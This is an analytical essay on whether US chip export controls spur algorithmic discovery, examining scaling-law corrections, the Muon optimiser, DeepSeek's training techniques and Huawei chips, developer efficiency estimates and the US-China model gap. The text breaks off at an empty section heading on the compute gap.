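A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little data. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained many of the largest models of the next two years on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

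In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Most had more than 500 million, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens using the same compute budget.

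The error was almost undetectable at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula for the compute-equivalent gain from switching to the corrected rule. By this formula, the gain is about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, so a laboratory that tried both rules at that scale would have got two equally good models. The gain rises to about 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³.

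The size of the gain in the largest models is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a factor of 1.75 for models like GPT-2 and 4 for models like Google's PaLM. The MIT formula gives about 26 for PaLM's compute budget, but it assumes that model size follows Kaplan's rule exactly. At that budget, the rule calls for a model with 2.3 trillion parameters, whereas PaLM had 540 billion.

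Later work complicates what otherwise looks like strong evidence that discovery needs scale. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's mistake and then removed its causes one by one, using models with no more than 901 million parameters. In their notation, the best model size grows with training compute C as C^a. Kaplan's unadjusted value of a was 0.88 and Hoffmann's was 0.5.

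The reproduction of Kaplan's experiment gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan had also used the same long warm-up, an initial period of small adjustments, for every model, so small models spent most of their training in it. Shortening the warm-up lowered the exponent to 0.60. Choosing the batch size and other settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

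Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly adjustments to the model shrink during training, because it was not matched to the length of each run. When Porian and colleagues corrected the schedule, having already corrected the warm-up, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the right rule with their larger experiments, but they apparently misidentified why Kaplan's was wrong.

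In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used even smaller models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the *embedding* parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. Kaplan had also left these out, and his adjusted exponent was 0.73. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one, so leaving them out skews the exponent far more in small experiments.

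One of Porian's scaling experiments took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the search for good settings took another 2 × 10²⁰. Eight H100s at 25 percent utilisation could do both in about two days, or somewhat longer if small models run inefficiently on the chips. Barnett's figure for the experiments behind the original correction is about 300 times as large.

That comparison overstates the value of small experiments, because Porian and colleagues already knew the answer. In 2021, a laboratory with eight chips had no particular reason to suspect Kaplan's warm-up period. The large experiments gave researchers a reason to look, and they required less care because each of the three errors shrinks as models grow. Researchers can therefore replace some compute with care. For the backfire argument to work, a chip shortage would have to lead to this sort of improvement, but a shortage does not by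 itself reveal which detail needs care.

### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

A more recent case, the Muon optimiser, began with hobbyist-sized experiments. An *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and for years nearly everyone used one called AdamW. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate it. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 through a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as fast as possible on eight H100s, the same kind of contest that METR later studied. Muon improved the speed record by about 35 percent.

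Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, then tried Muon on larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that the original version learned faster at first, but that some parameters grew too large in longer runs. They added weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero, and scaled each update to suit the shape of its matrix. They estimate that Muon with these changes needed about half as much compute as AdamW. They used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters.

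Moonshot had another problem while developing Kimi K2, its model with a trillion parameters. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the scores that determine how much weight the model gives one token when processing another grew out of control. Moonshot's technical report for Kimi K2 (2025) describes a fix that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever a score passes a limit.

A small contest was enough to find Muon, but a laboratory that could run only experiments of that size would not have encountered these problems, let alone solved them. Achieving the gain in a large model required experiments on models much larger than the contest's, though still far smaller than the final one.

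Researchers disagree about how well Muon's advantage over AdamW holds in larger models. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). The speed-up from the best Muon-type optimisers fell from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. They also found that poorly tuned baselines had inflated many earlier claims. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in effect attributed the decline to scaling the settings wrongly. With better rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as models grow, they measured a steady speed-up of 1.4 times between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

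If Qiu and colleagues are right, gains often appear to fade with scale because researchers haven't adjusted the method for larger models. A small laboratory could learn the right rules for adjusting it from a series of small models, as Porian and colleagues did. But both benchmarks stop at around a billion parameters, so neither can confirm Moonshot's estimate for much larger models.

### Improvements that shrink, and some that small models cannot show

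The gain from better data may be largest in small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh's website, combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer data a 12-fold gain. As in the MIT experiments, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. It was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with a product of 44.

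The article warns against applying these figures to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so careful selection of data helps them a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites research that reaches a similar conclusion about filtering data. A laboratory that relied on small tests could spend months on a filter that makes its largest model worse. For the model designs, small tests may instead understate the gains, because several of the newer features mainly keep large training runs stable, and small runs hardly need them.

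Some methods cannot be tested on small models. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model that never gets one right has nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks this kind of training is probably scale-dependent but says there is no conclusive evidence. A laboratory would need a fairly capable model to start such research, but it could use one that another developer had published instead of training its own.

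### How large a test has to be

Compute can also make up for weak judgement in building and tuning a model. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, because it might still be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. At small scale, a poor implementation of a good idea can lose to a well-tuned version of the old one. To recognise the same discovery, researchers with few chips must therefore implement and tune new ideas better than researchers with many.

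Davidson questioned the importance of frontier-scale experiments because researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Josephson partly agrees but replies that leading laboratories now consider experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s small, and that tests of this size are probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods. The history of Muon fits his reply fairly well.

But it makes his case for export controls weaker than it sounds. Most universities cannot obtain a cluster of 100 H100s, but a large Chinese developer can. DeepSeek bought enough A100s before the controls to run about 30 such tests at once, if it used them for nothing else. Losing more chips would rarely prevent a laboratory of that size from making a whole class of discoveries, though it would have to test fewer ideas.

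## What chip limits changed at DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories

People who argue that export controls backfire by spurring discovery most often cite DeepSeek. Its researchers publish their methods in unusual detail, so we can compare each technique with the hardware limit it was meant to overcome. A technique supports the backfire argument if it was new and DeepSeek would have had less reason to look for it with unrestricted chips. Most of DeepSeek's techniques meet only one of these conditions.

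### What the rules took away

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the first export controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 shares the H100's basic design, but that Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also cut the chip's performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use.

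The controls seem to have limited the number of chips as well. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but its engineers report that it installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints." This is good evidence that the rules kept the company from building a much larger cluster.

### How the techniques work

When a language model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores a *key* for each earlier token, which it uses to judge relevance, and a *value*, which holds the token's information. This store grows with the length of the text and soon fills a chip's memory. DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one short list of numbers, c, and rebuilds the keys k and values v from it when needed:

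c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the three matrices W are learned in training. The model also stores a small key that records the token's position. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that latent attention reduces storage by up to 93.3 percent.

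DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts uses smaller experts, and more of them. In an ordinary design, the model might send each token to 2 of 16 experts, which allows 120 combinations. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes splitting each expert into four, so that the model picks 8 of 64. The amount of computing stays the same, but there are more than 4.4 billion possible combinations, and each expert can specialise more narrowly. A few shared experts process every token, so the others do not all have to learn the same common knowledge. V3 has 256 small experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. By DeepSeek's estimate, training V3 takes about a tenth as much computing per token as training the largest Llama 3.1.

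But the experts sit on different servers, connected by a slow network. If a token's eight experts were on eight servers, the system would send the token across that network eight times. V3 therefore limits each token to four servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model adds up the scores of the best two experts on each server, selects the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the eight experts from those. Each selected server receives one copy of the token and passes it to the right chips over NVLink.

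DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory each number takes up and in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the software to round many small ones badly. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to each group of 128 activations (the numbers passing through the model) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent, so after every 128 products DeepSeek's software moves the running total to a part of the chip that adds with 32 bits. In tests, the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) stayed within 0.25 percent of what 16-bit training gave.

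Even with the limit of four servers, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing, so DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe that lets them do both at once. DualPipe pairs a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, with a backward pass on other data, which calculates how to correct the model's parameters. The chips send data for one pass while they compute for the other.

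DualPipe also reduces the time that chips sit idle waiting for one another. For a model divided into P stages, the idle time under two older schedules and DualPipe is:

- 1F1B: (P − 1)(F + B)
- ZeroBubble: (P − 1)(F + B − 2W)
- DualPipe: (P/2 − 1)(D + B − 3W)

Suppose a forward pass (F) takes 1 unit of time and a backward pass (B) takes 2, including 1 for computing the parameter gradients (W). Suppose also that an overlapped forward and backward pair (D) takes 3, so overlapping saves no time. With V3's 16 pipeline stages, the idle time is 45 units under the standard 1F1B schedule, 15 under ZeroBubble and 14 under DualPipe. ZeroBubble had already removed most of the idle time, so DualPipe's main contribution was to run communication during computation. It does this by keeping two copies of the model's parameters and feeding in data from both ends of the pipeline. *A Review of DeepSeek Models'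 Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cites later work showing that feeding in data from both ends was unnecessary.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time, an idea Meta's researchers had published. The second prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### Which techniques scarcity explains

In this table, "redirection" means work on a problem that restricted hardware made more pressing.

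| Technique | Hardware limit it answers | Did it exist earlier? | Did unconstrained laboratories use it? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Chip memory | No, but other methods shared stored data to save memory | Meta used one of the other methods in Llama 3.1 | Discovery |
| Fine-grained experts | Total compute | Only with larger experts | Google used larger experts | Discovery that refines an older method |
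| Routing to four servers | Slow links between servers | V2 had a similar limit | No known case | Redirection |
| 8-bit training | Total compute and memory | Yes, in Nvidia's software and in published trials | In trials; the closed laboratories do not say | Early adoption, with new fixes |
| DualPipe | Slow links between servers | Partly, in ZeroBubble and similar schedules | They had other schedules | Redirection that produced a new method |
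| Multi-token prediction | Slow text generation | Yes | Meta, in research | Early adoption |

Latent attention and fine-grained experts are the two clearest discoveries, and both address limits that owners of H100s also faced. The H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as a standard H100. Zhao and colleagues attribute the need to save memory to a general trend, in which models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000 percent a year while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50 percent. A chip shortage does make saving memory or compute more valuable, but so does a small budget.

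The work on 8-bit training has little to do with the export rules either. The imprecise addition is a fault of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100. Nvidia had also announced that its next generation would support finely grouped scales in hardware, so a company with no shortage of chips was already working toward the same method. DeepSeek was the first to show publicly that the method worked in a very large model, but others in the field would probably have done so soon.

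The remaining techniques are more closely linked to the controls, though less directly than it seems. Nvidia slowed the connections inside each server, whereas the four-server limit reduces traffic between servers. Connections inside a server are about four times as fast as those between servers on the H800, and would be about nine times as fast on an H100 with the same network, so a laboratory with H100s would have had at least as much reason to limit that traffic. The most direct response to the slower connections was a sensible decision not to use tensor parallelism, a standard technique that splits each calculation among the chips in a server and depends on fast NVLink.

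The techniques that owe most to restricted links are therefore the least useful to everyone else. DeepSeek later dropped one of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its next major model, explains that the company removed the limit on servers after redesigning how it divides work among chips. The limit had narrowed each token's choice of experts, a drawback DeepSeek had accepted because communication was slow.

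Zhao and colleagues also calculated that, on DeepSeek's network, a model like V3 can write at most 67 tokens per second in a single answer, whatever software it runs. With the much faster links of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. Slower writing delays reinforcement learning experiments, which require a model to write huge numbers of answers. The comparison ignores many practical problems, and a cluster can make up some of the loss by writing many answers at once.

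### What $5.576 million paid for

V3's reported cost covers 2.788 million H800-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* plainly states that this cost omits other work, including ablation experiments, which change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

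In one of those experiments, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models similar to V2 and to a small version of V2, using about a trillion tokens. V3 took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, and V2 needs 62 percent as much computing per token, so we estimate that one run of the larger model took about 112,000 hours. Comparing 8-bit with 16-bit training requires a second run, which brings the total to at least 223,000 hours, or about $450,000. Testing one technique at one size therefore cost about 8 percent of V3's reported total, and the true figure is probably higher because 16-bit training is slower.

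A laboratory with only eight H800s would need 19 months for one of those runs. DeepSeek saved compute by testing ideas on small models first, tuning them briefly on larger ones and then combining them in a single full-scale run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this approach to the "prohibitive cost" of thorough testing at full scale. The backfire argument depends on this kind of careful selection of experiments, although laboratories with plenty of chips also test on small models first.

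DeepSeek's papers also describe one failed attempt to work around slow links between chips. The engineers invented a number format called LogFMT to compress the data that chips send one another. In models with about 7 billion parameters, it was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from the format could add 50 to 100 percent to the communication time, so DeepSeek didn't use it in V3.

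DeepSeek could run such experiments partly because it had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls. In a year, those chips could supply the equivalent of roughly 27 million H100-hours, nearly ten times the computing time covered by V3's reported cost. That is an upper limit, since no laboratory keeps all its chips busy and A100s cannot do 8-bit training.

DeepSeek published its work on fine-grained experts in January 2024, three months after the United States ended sales of the H800, so it must have done much of the research while it could still legally buy chips that computed as fast as the H100. It also had a good stock of older chips. One of DeepSeek's two main discoveries therefore came from a laboratory under mild restrictions, which makes it poor evidence of what severe scarcity does.

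### DeepSeek V4 and the Kimi models

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its main innovation is a way of handling very long texts with less computation and storage. Some layers merge the stored data for every few tokens into a single entry and use only the most relevant entries. Others merge the data for many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and a tenth of the storage that V3.2, the previous model, needs.

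This looks like a genuine discovery, and it suits a company short of chips. At that length, the same chips could process up to 3.7 times as many tokens if computing speed were the only limit. But DeepSeek says it did the work to handle long documents and long chains of reasoning, which American companies want to do just as much. V4 also uses the Muon optimiser, which came from a public contest unrelated to export controls.

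DeepSeek went further in overlapping communication with computation. V4 divides its experts into small groups, so that chips can start on one group while data for the next is still arriving. Communication takes no extra time as long as

C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d = 6,144

where C is the chip's speed in operations per second and B is the speed of its links in bytes per second. The length of the list of numbers that represents a token, h, cancels out, and d is the inner width of an expert. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second thus needs links of only about 163 gigabytes per second, and anything faster is largely wasted. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as without the overlap.

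DeepSeek's engineers have considerably weakened the effect of restricting link speed, one of the two thresholds in the 2022 rule. This is probably the best example of a control prompting useful software. It is less relevant to the current rules, which restrict processing power, because overlapping communication with computation doesn't increase the number of operations a chip can perform.

It is harder to establish what scarcity delayed. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V4-Pro, with 33 trillion training tokens, would have needed about three times as much pre-training compute as V3. At the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI chips would have grown about fivefold in the sixteen months between the two models. DeepSeek's largest training run therefore seems to have grown more slowly than the world's stock of chips. A shortage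 would explain this, but so would a decision to use more of its compute for research or serving customers. DeepSeek also released R1 and several versions of V3 during those sixteen months, so the gap was not simply a delay.

DeepSeek says that, to reduce risk, it kept many components in V4 that had passed only preliminary tests. This made the design "relatively complex," and the company plans to find out later which components are essential. It also used two techniques to keep training stable without fully understanding why they work. A laboratory with more research compute could have run more of the experiments that answer such questions. But it might still have skipped them to meet a deadline, so this is only suggestive evidence that limited compute was the reason.

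Other Chinese laboratories are still trying to build larger models. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a South China Morning Post report that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba's Qwen team both believe in scaling. Qwen planned models with more than 10 trillion parameters. Moonshot estimates that the Muon optimizer saved it a lot of compute on K2, but it adopted and improved Muon rather than inventing it. If chip scarcity played a part, it helped Moonshot train a bigger model.

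### The move to Huawei chips

The largest change since 2025 has been the effort to replace Nvidia. When V4 came out, Huawei claimed that the model was partly trained on its chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that V4-Pro had been post-trained on a cluster of about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, with all of its parameters adjusted. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the work to a team led by Huawei. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper on post-training the V4 models with Ascend chips, appeared the following month.

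Post-training took only 0.2 percent of V3's reported training hours, so the announcement is weak evidence that Huawei's chips can train a leading model from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers have done well at running models but are struggling with training them, which is far more complex.

DeepSeek has put a lot of its own engineering into closing this gap. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs," while Huawei has no leading laboratory to prove that its chips work. Just before China's national holiday in October, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software packages. They include its programs for 8-bit arithmetic, latent attention and sending tokens to experts, all of which already ran on Nvidia's chips.

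This is almost pure redirection. The engineers made existing methods run on different hardware, when they could have spent that time looking for better methods. Their work resembles that of the British machine makers on Indian cotton. It gives China a valuable second source of chips, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train any model.

The Chinese government has contributed to this shift along with US export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that it has ordered companies to buy domestic chips and told customs officers to block H200s at the border. These orders therefore account for some of the chip scarcity in 2026 and some of the pressure to write software for Huawei's chips.

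The next test will be DeepSeek V5, which DeepSeek plans to train mainly on Huawei's newer chips, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). The plan is unconfirmed, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to a Chinese newspaper that cited several people in the industry. It is consistent with The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, which reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin deliveries as early as the fourth quarter.

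DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. If the plan succeeds, the company will have far more compute than it did when it made its best-known discoveries. DeepSeek would have less reason to spend so heavily on compute if it believed its success came from scarcity.

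### What the people involved say

Liang has said that Chinese AI trails American AI by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He has an obvious interest in this explanation, because it flatters his researchers and he was raising billions of yuan, much of which would presumably be spent on chips. But saying publicly that Chinese AI is behind could also put investors off. DeepSeek briefly suspended the fundraising after comments about competition with America, widely attributed to Liang, spread on social media.

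His claim is about how far China lags, which also depends on what American companies do. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, spoke more directly about research. According to TrendForce, he said at an industry event that day-to-day delivery increasingly ties up computing resources at the expense of research and development. In January 2026, he put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs in the next three to five years at less than 20 percent. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) links his pessimism to the export controls, which have led many Chinese companies to put customers before long-term research.

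If Lin is right, research can lose a much larger share of its compute than the company as a whole. Suppose a company divides 10 units of compute equally between customers and research, then loses 3 units after promising its customers the same service as before. Research falls from 5 units to 2, a 60 percent cut, although the company lost only 30 percent of its compute.

Lin had his own reasons to stress this. The head of a research team usually wants a larger share of the company's chips, and low expectations are easier to meet. There is also a rival explanation for the shortage of research, and more chips would not necessarily fix the problem it describes. The brokerage Longport, in its account of a January summit where Lin spoke alongside the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, concludes that China most lacks tolerance for uncertainty. It urges companies to escape the pressure for guaranteed results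 and put resources into ideas that may fail.

People who welcome the controls' effects tend to work for companies that sell chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's chairman thanked the United States for encouraging Chinese firms to invest in research and build their own technology. According to *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025), Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that China can work around the controls with open-source design and better ways of packaging chips together. Huawei benefits when its main foreign competitor cannot sell in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes the bans, which cost his company sales.

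Huawei's leaders may well be right about chips, but a stronger Chinese chip industry is not evidence of faster discovery of algorithms. Liang and Lin, who have run laboratories that train models, both treat the chip shortage as a handicap. Their view deserves more weight than the chipmakers' optimism, though each would want more compute even if having less made his researchers more inventive.

### What one success can show

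People began citing DeepSeek after it succeeded, so it is much weaker evidence than if someone had picked it out in 2022 and predicted that export controls would make it more inventive.

We should expect to hear about a success like DeepSeek's whether export controls raise or lower each laboratory's chance of one. As an invented example, suppose 20 Chinese laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of a famous efficiency breakthrough without controls, and treat those chances as independent, although they are not really so. If controls halve each laboratory's chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 64 percent. If controls double it, the probability is 99 percent. Someone who initially thought halving and doubling were equally likely should therefore put the probability of doubling at only 61 percent after learning that at least one laboratory succeeded. The figure would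 be 80 percent if that person had named the successful laboratory in advance.

The other Chinese laboratories are rarely cited, but they are as important to this question as DeepSeek. DeepSeek produced five of the six Chinese innovations in Barnett's catalogue. All the other Chinese laboratories together produced one, although they faced the same export controls. Barnett's choice of models exaggerates the contrast, but if scarcity alone made researchers inventive, we would expect the innovations to be spread across more laboratories.

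Something other than chip scarcity must distinguish DeepSeek. Possible explanations include its rich parent fund, its 10,000 A100s and its engineers' deep understanding of hardware. It probably had more chips than most Chinese startups or universities, so its success could support the view that compute helps. But compute alone explains the difference no better than scarcity does. Alibaba and ByteDance, which Zhao and colleagues list among the companies with clusters of tens of thousands of chips or more, did not match DeepSeek's impact in early 2025.

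DeepSeek showed that a laboratory with a few thousand good chips and excellent engineers can make important discoveries under export controls of the kind in force before 2025. Its papers don't establish whether the same engineers would have found more with 16,000 H100s.

Luck has since become a less convincing explanation of China's strength in AI. By the time V4 appeared, several domestic rivals had caught up with DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro performed about as well as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on tasks that require a model to act on its own. But these laboratories could all read DeepSeek's papers, so their progress may come more from shared methods than from what each discovered under chip limits.

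## How constrained and unconstrained developers compare

If a shortage of chips makes laboratories better at finding efficient methods, those with few chips should get more capability from each unit of training compute than those with many. DeepSeek's record alone cannot settle this, because people chose it as an example after it succeeded. Comparing many developers reduces this selection bias, but companies differ in much more than their chip supply.

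### Efficiency across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and estimated its training compute as six operations per parameter per token. They then fitted this equation:

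ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + ε

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute, and ε is the residual for each model.

A developer's compute factor is how many times as much compute a typical small developer would need to get the same score. It equals 10 raised to the developer's term divided by β. DeepSeek's term is 0.282 and β is 0.789, so its factor is 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3. Microsoft's factor is 60.5. The other figures in this table follow from the published coefficients in the same way.

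| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers, all models | Efficiency relative to DeepSeek, larger models only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 13 | 7.0 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia | 62 | below 0.001 |

Chinese developers don't stand out as more efficient. DeepSeek, Qwen and 01.AI, a Beijing startup, have efficiency factors from 2.3 to 23 in the full sample, while the American companies range from 4.8 to 62. But the ranking is too unstable to support a firm conclusion. Nvidia comes first in the full sample but last, by a very wide margin, among the 61 larger models. DeepSeek's factor could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8, given its standard error. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company, with a 41-fold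 difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

The result for the best models is firmer. Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent, and the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent, a rise of 2.5 on the regression's scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5 did 1.3 worse than its compute, date and developer would predict. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is an outsider's guess, but compute is still the main factor when the regression excludes every model whose compute was guessed this way.

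This is good evidence that a developer short of training compute will struggle to lead, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it will discover efficient algorithms. A developer could find new methods quickly and still have a weaker best model than its competitors.

### Whether low scores count against pressure

DeepSeek, the most famous constrained laboratory, has the lowest factor of the ten, but this should not count against the pressure effect, mainly because of how the regression counts DeepSeek's compute. Mertens and colleagues put V3's training at 10^25.8 operations, which their formula gives when all 671 billion parameters are counted. Counting only the 37 billion that V3 uses for any one token makes the figure about 18 times lower. The higher count apparently hides the saving from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Applying the same correction to every DeepSeek model would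 raise its factor to about 41, but the earliest models used all their parameters for every token and so don't need it. Other companies' models may also need corrections.

Teacher models cause the opposite error. When a developer trains a small model on text that a larger one wrote, the formula counts only the small model's compute. In this period, Microsoft specialised in small models called Phi, which it trained partly on text from OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on the test, by cutting down a larger model and briefly retraining the smaller version. Microsoft's and Nvidia's high factors therefore partly reflect compute already used to train larger models.

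Small models are also easier to improve, because a company can afford to repeat the experiments. Mertens and colleagues found some sign that developers of larger models were less efficient, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

A laboratory that publishes its methods could also be the best in the world at discovery and still have an ordinary developer factor. When DeepSeek publishes a method and others adopt it, the gain counts toward the shared period term, which came to 7.5-fold, and DeepSeek's advantage over the others shrinks.

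The data also exclude reasoning models such as R1 and stop in March 2025, when Chinese laboratories had faced only a few years of fairly loose restrictions. Training has also shifted toward post-training. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. The regression should therefore do little to change views of the pressure effect, though it makes it harder to claim that constrained laboratories were clearly more efficient than everyone else.

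### How far China trails

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models about six to eight months behind the best American ones. Before the latest restrictions, the gap was usually around six months, according to Hindustan Times. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in five fields and placed it eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

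CAISI also believes the gap is widening. The Decoder notes that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index by Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap at the time. By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so it is unclear how much of the difference was new.

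Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed," with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. This widely quoted figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap* gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

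A percentage means little on such a scale, because its zero point is arbitrary. On the usual formula for these ratings, a lead of 39 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. Voters also preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini about 56 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even though GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some other tests. Votes on everyday answers are therefore a poor measure of a gap in difficult work.

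### How large the compute gap is

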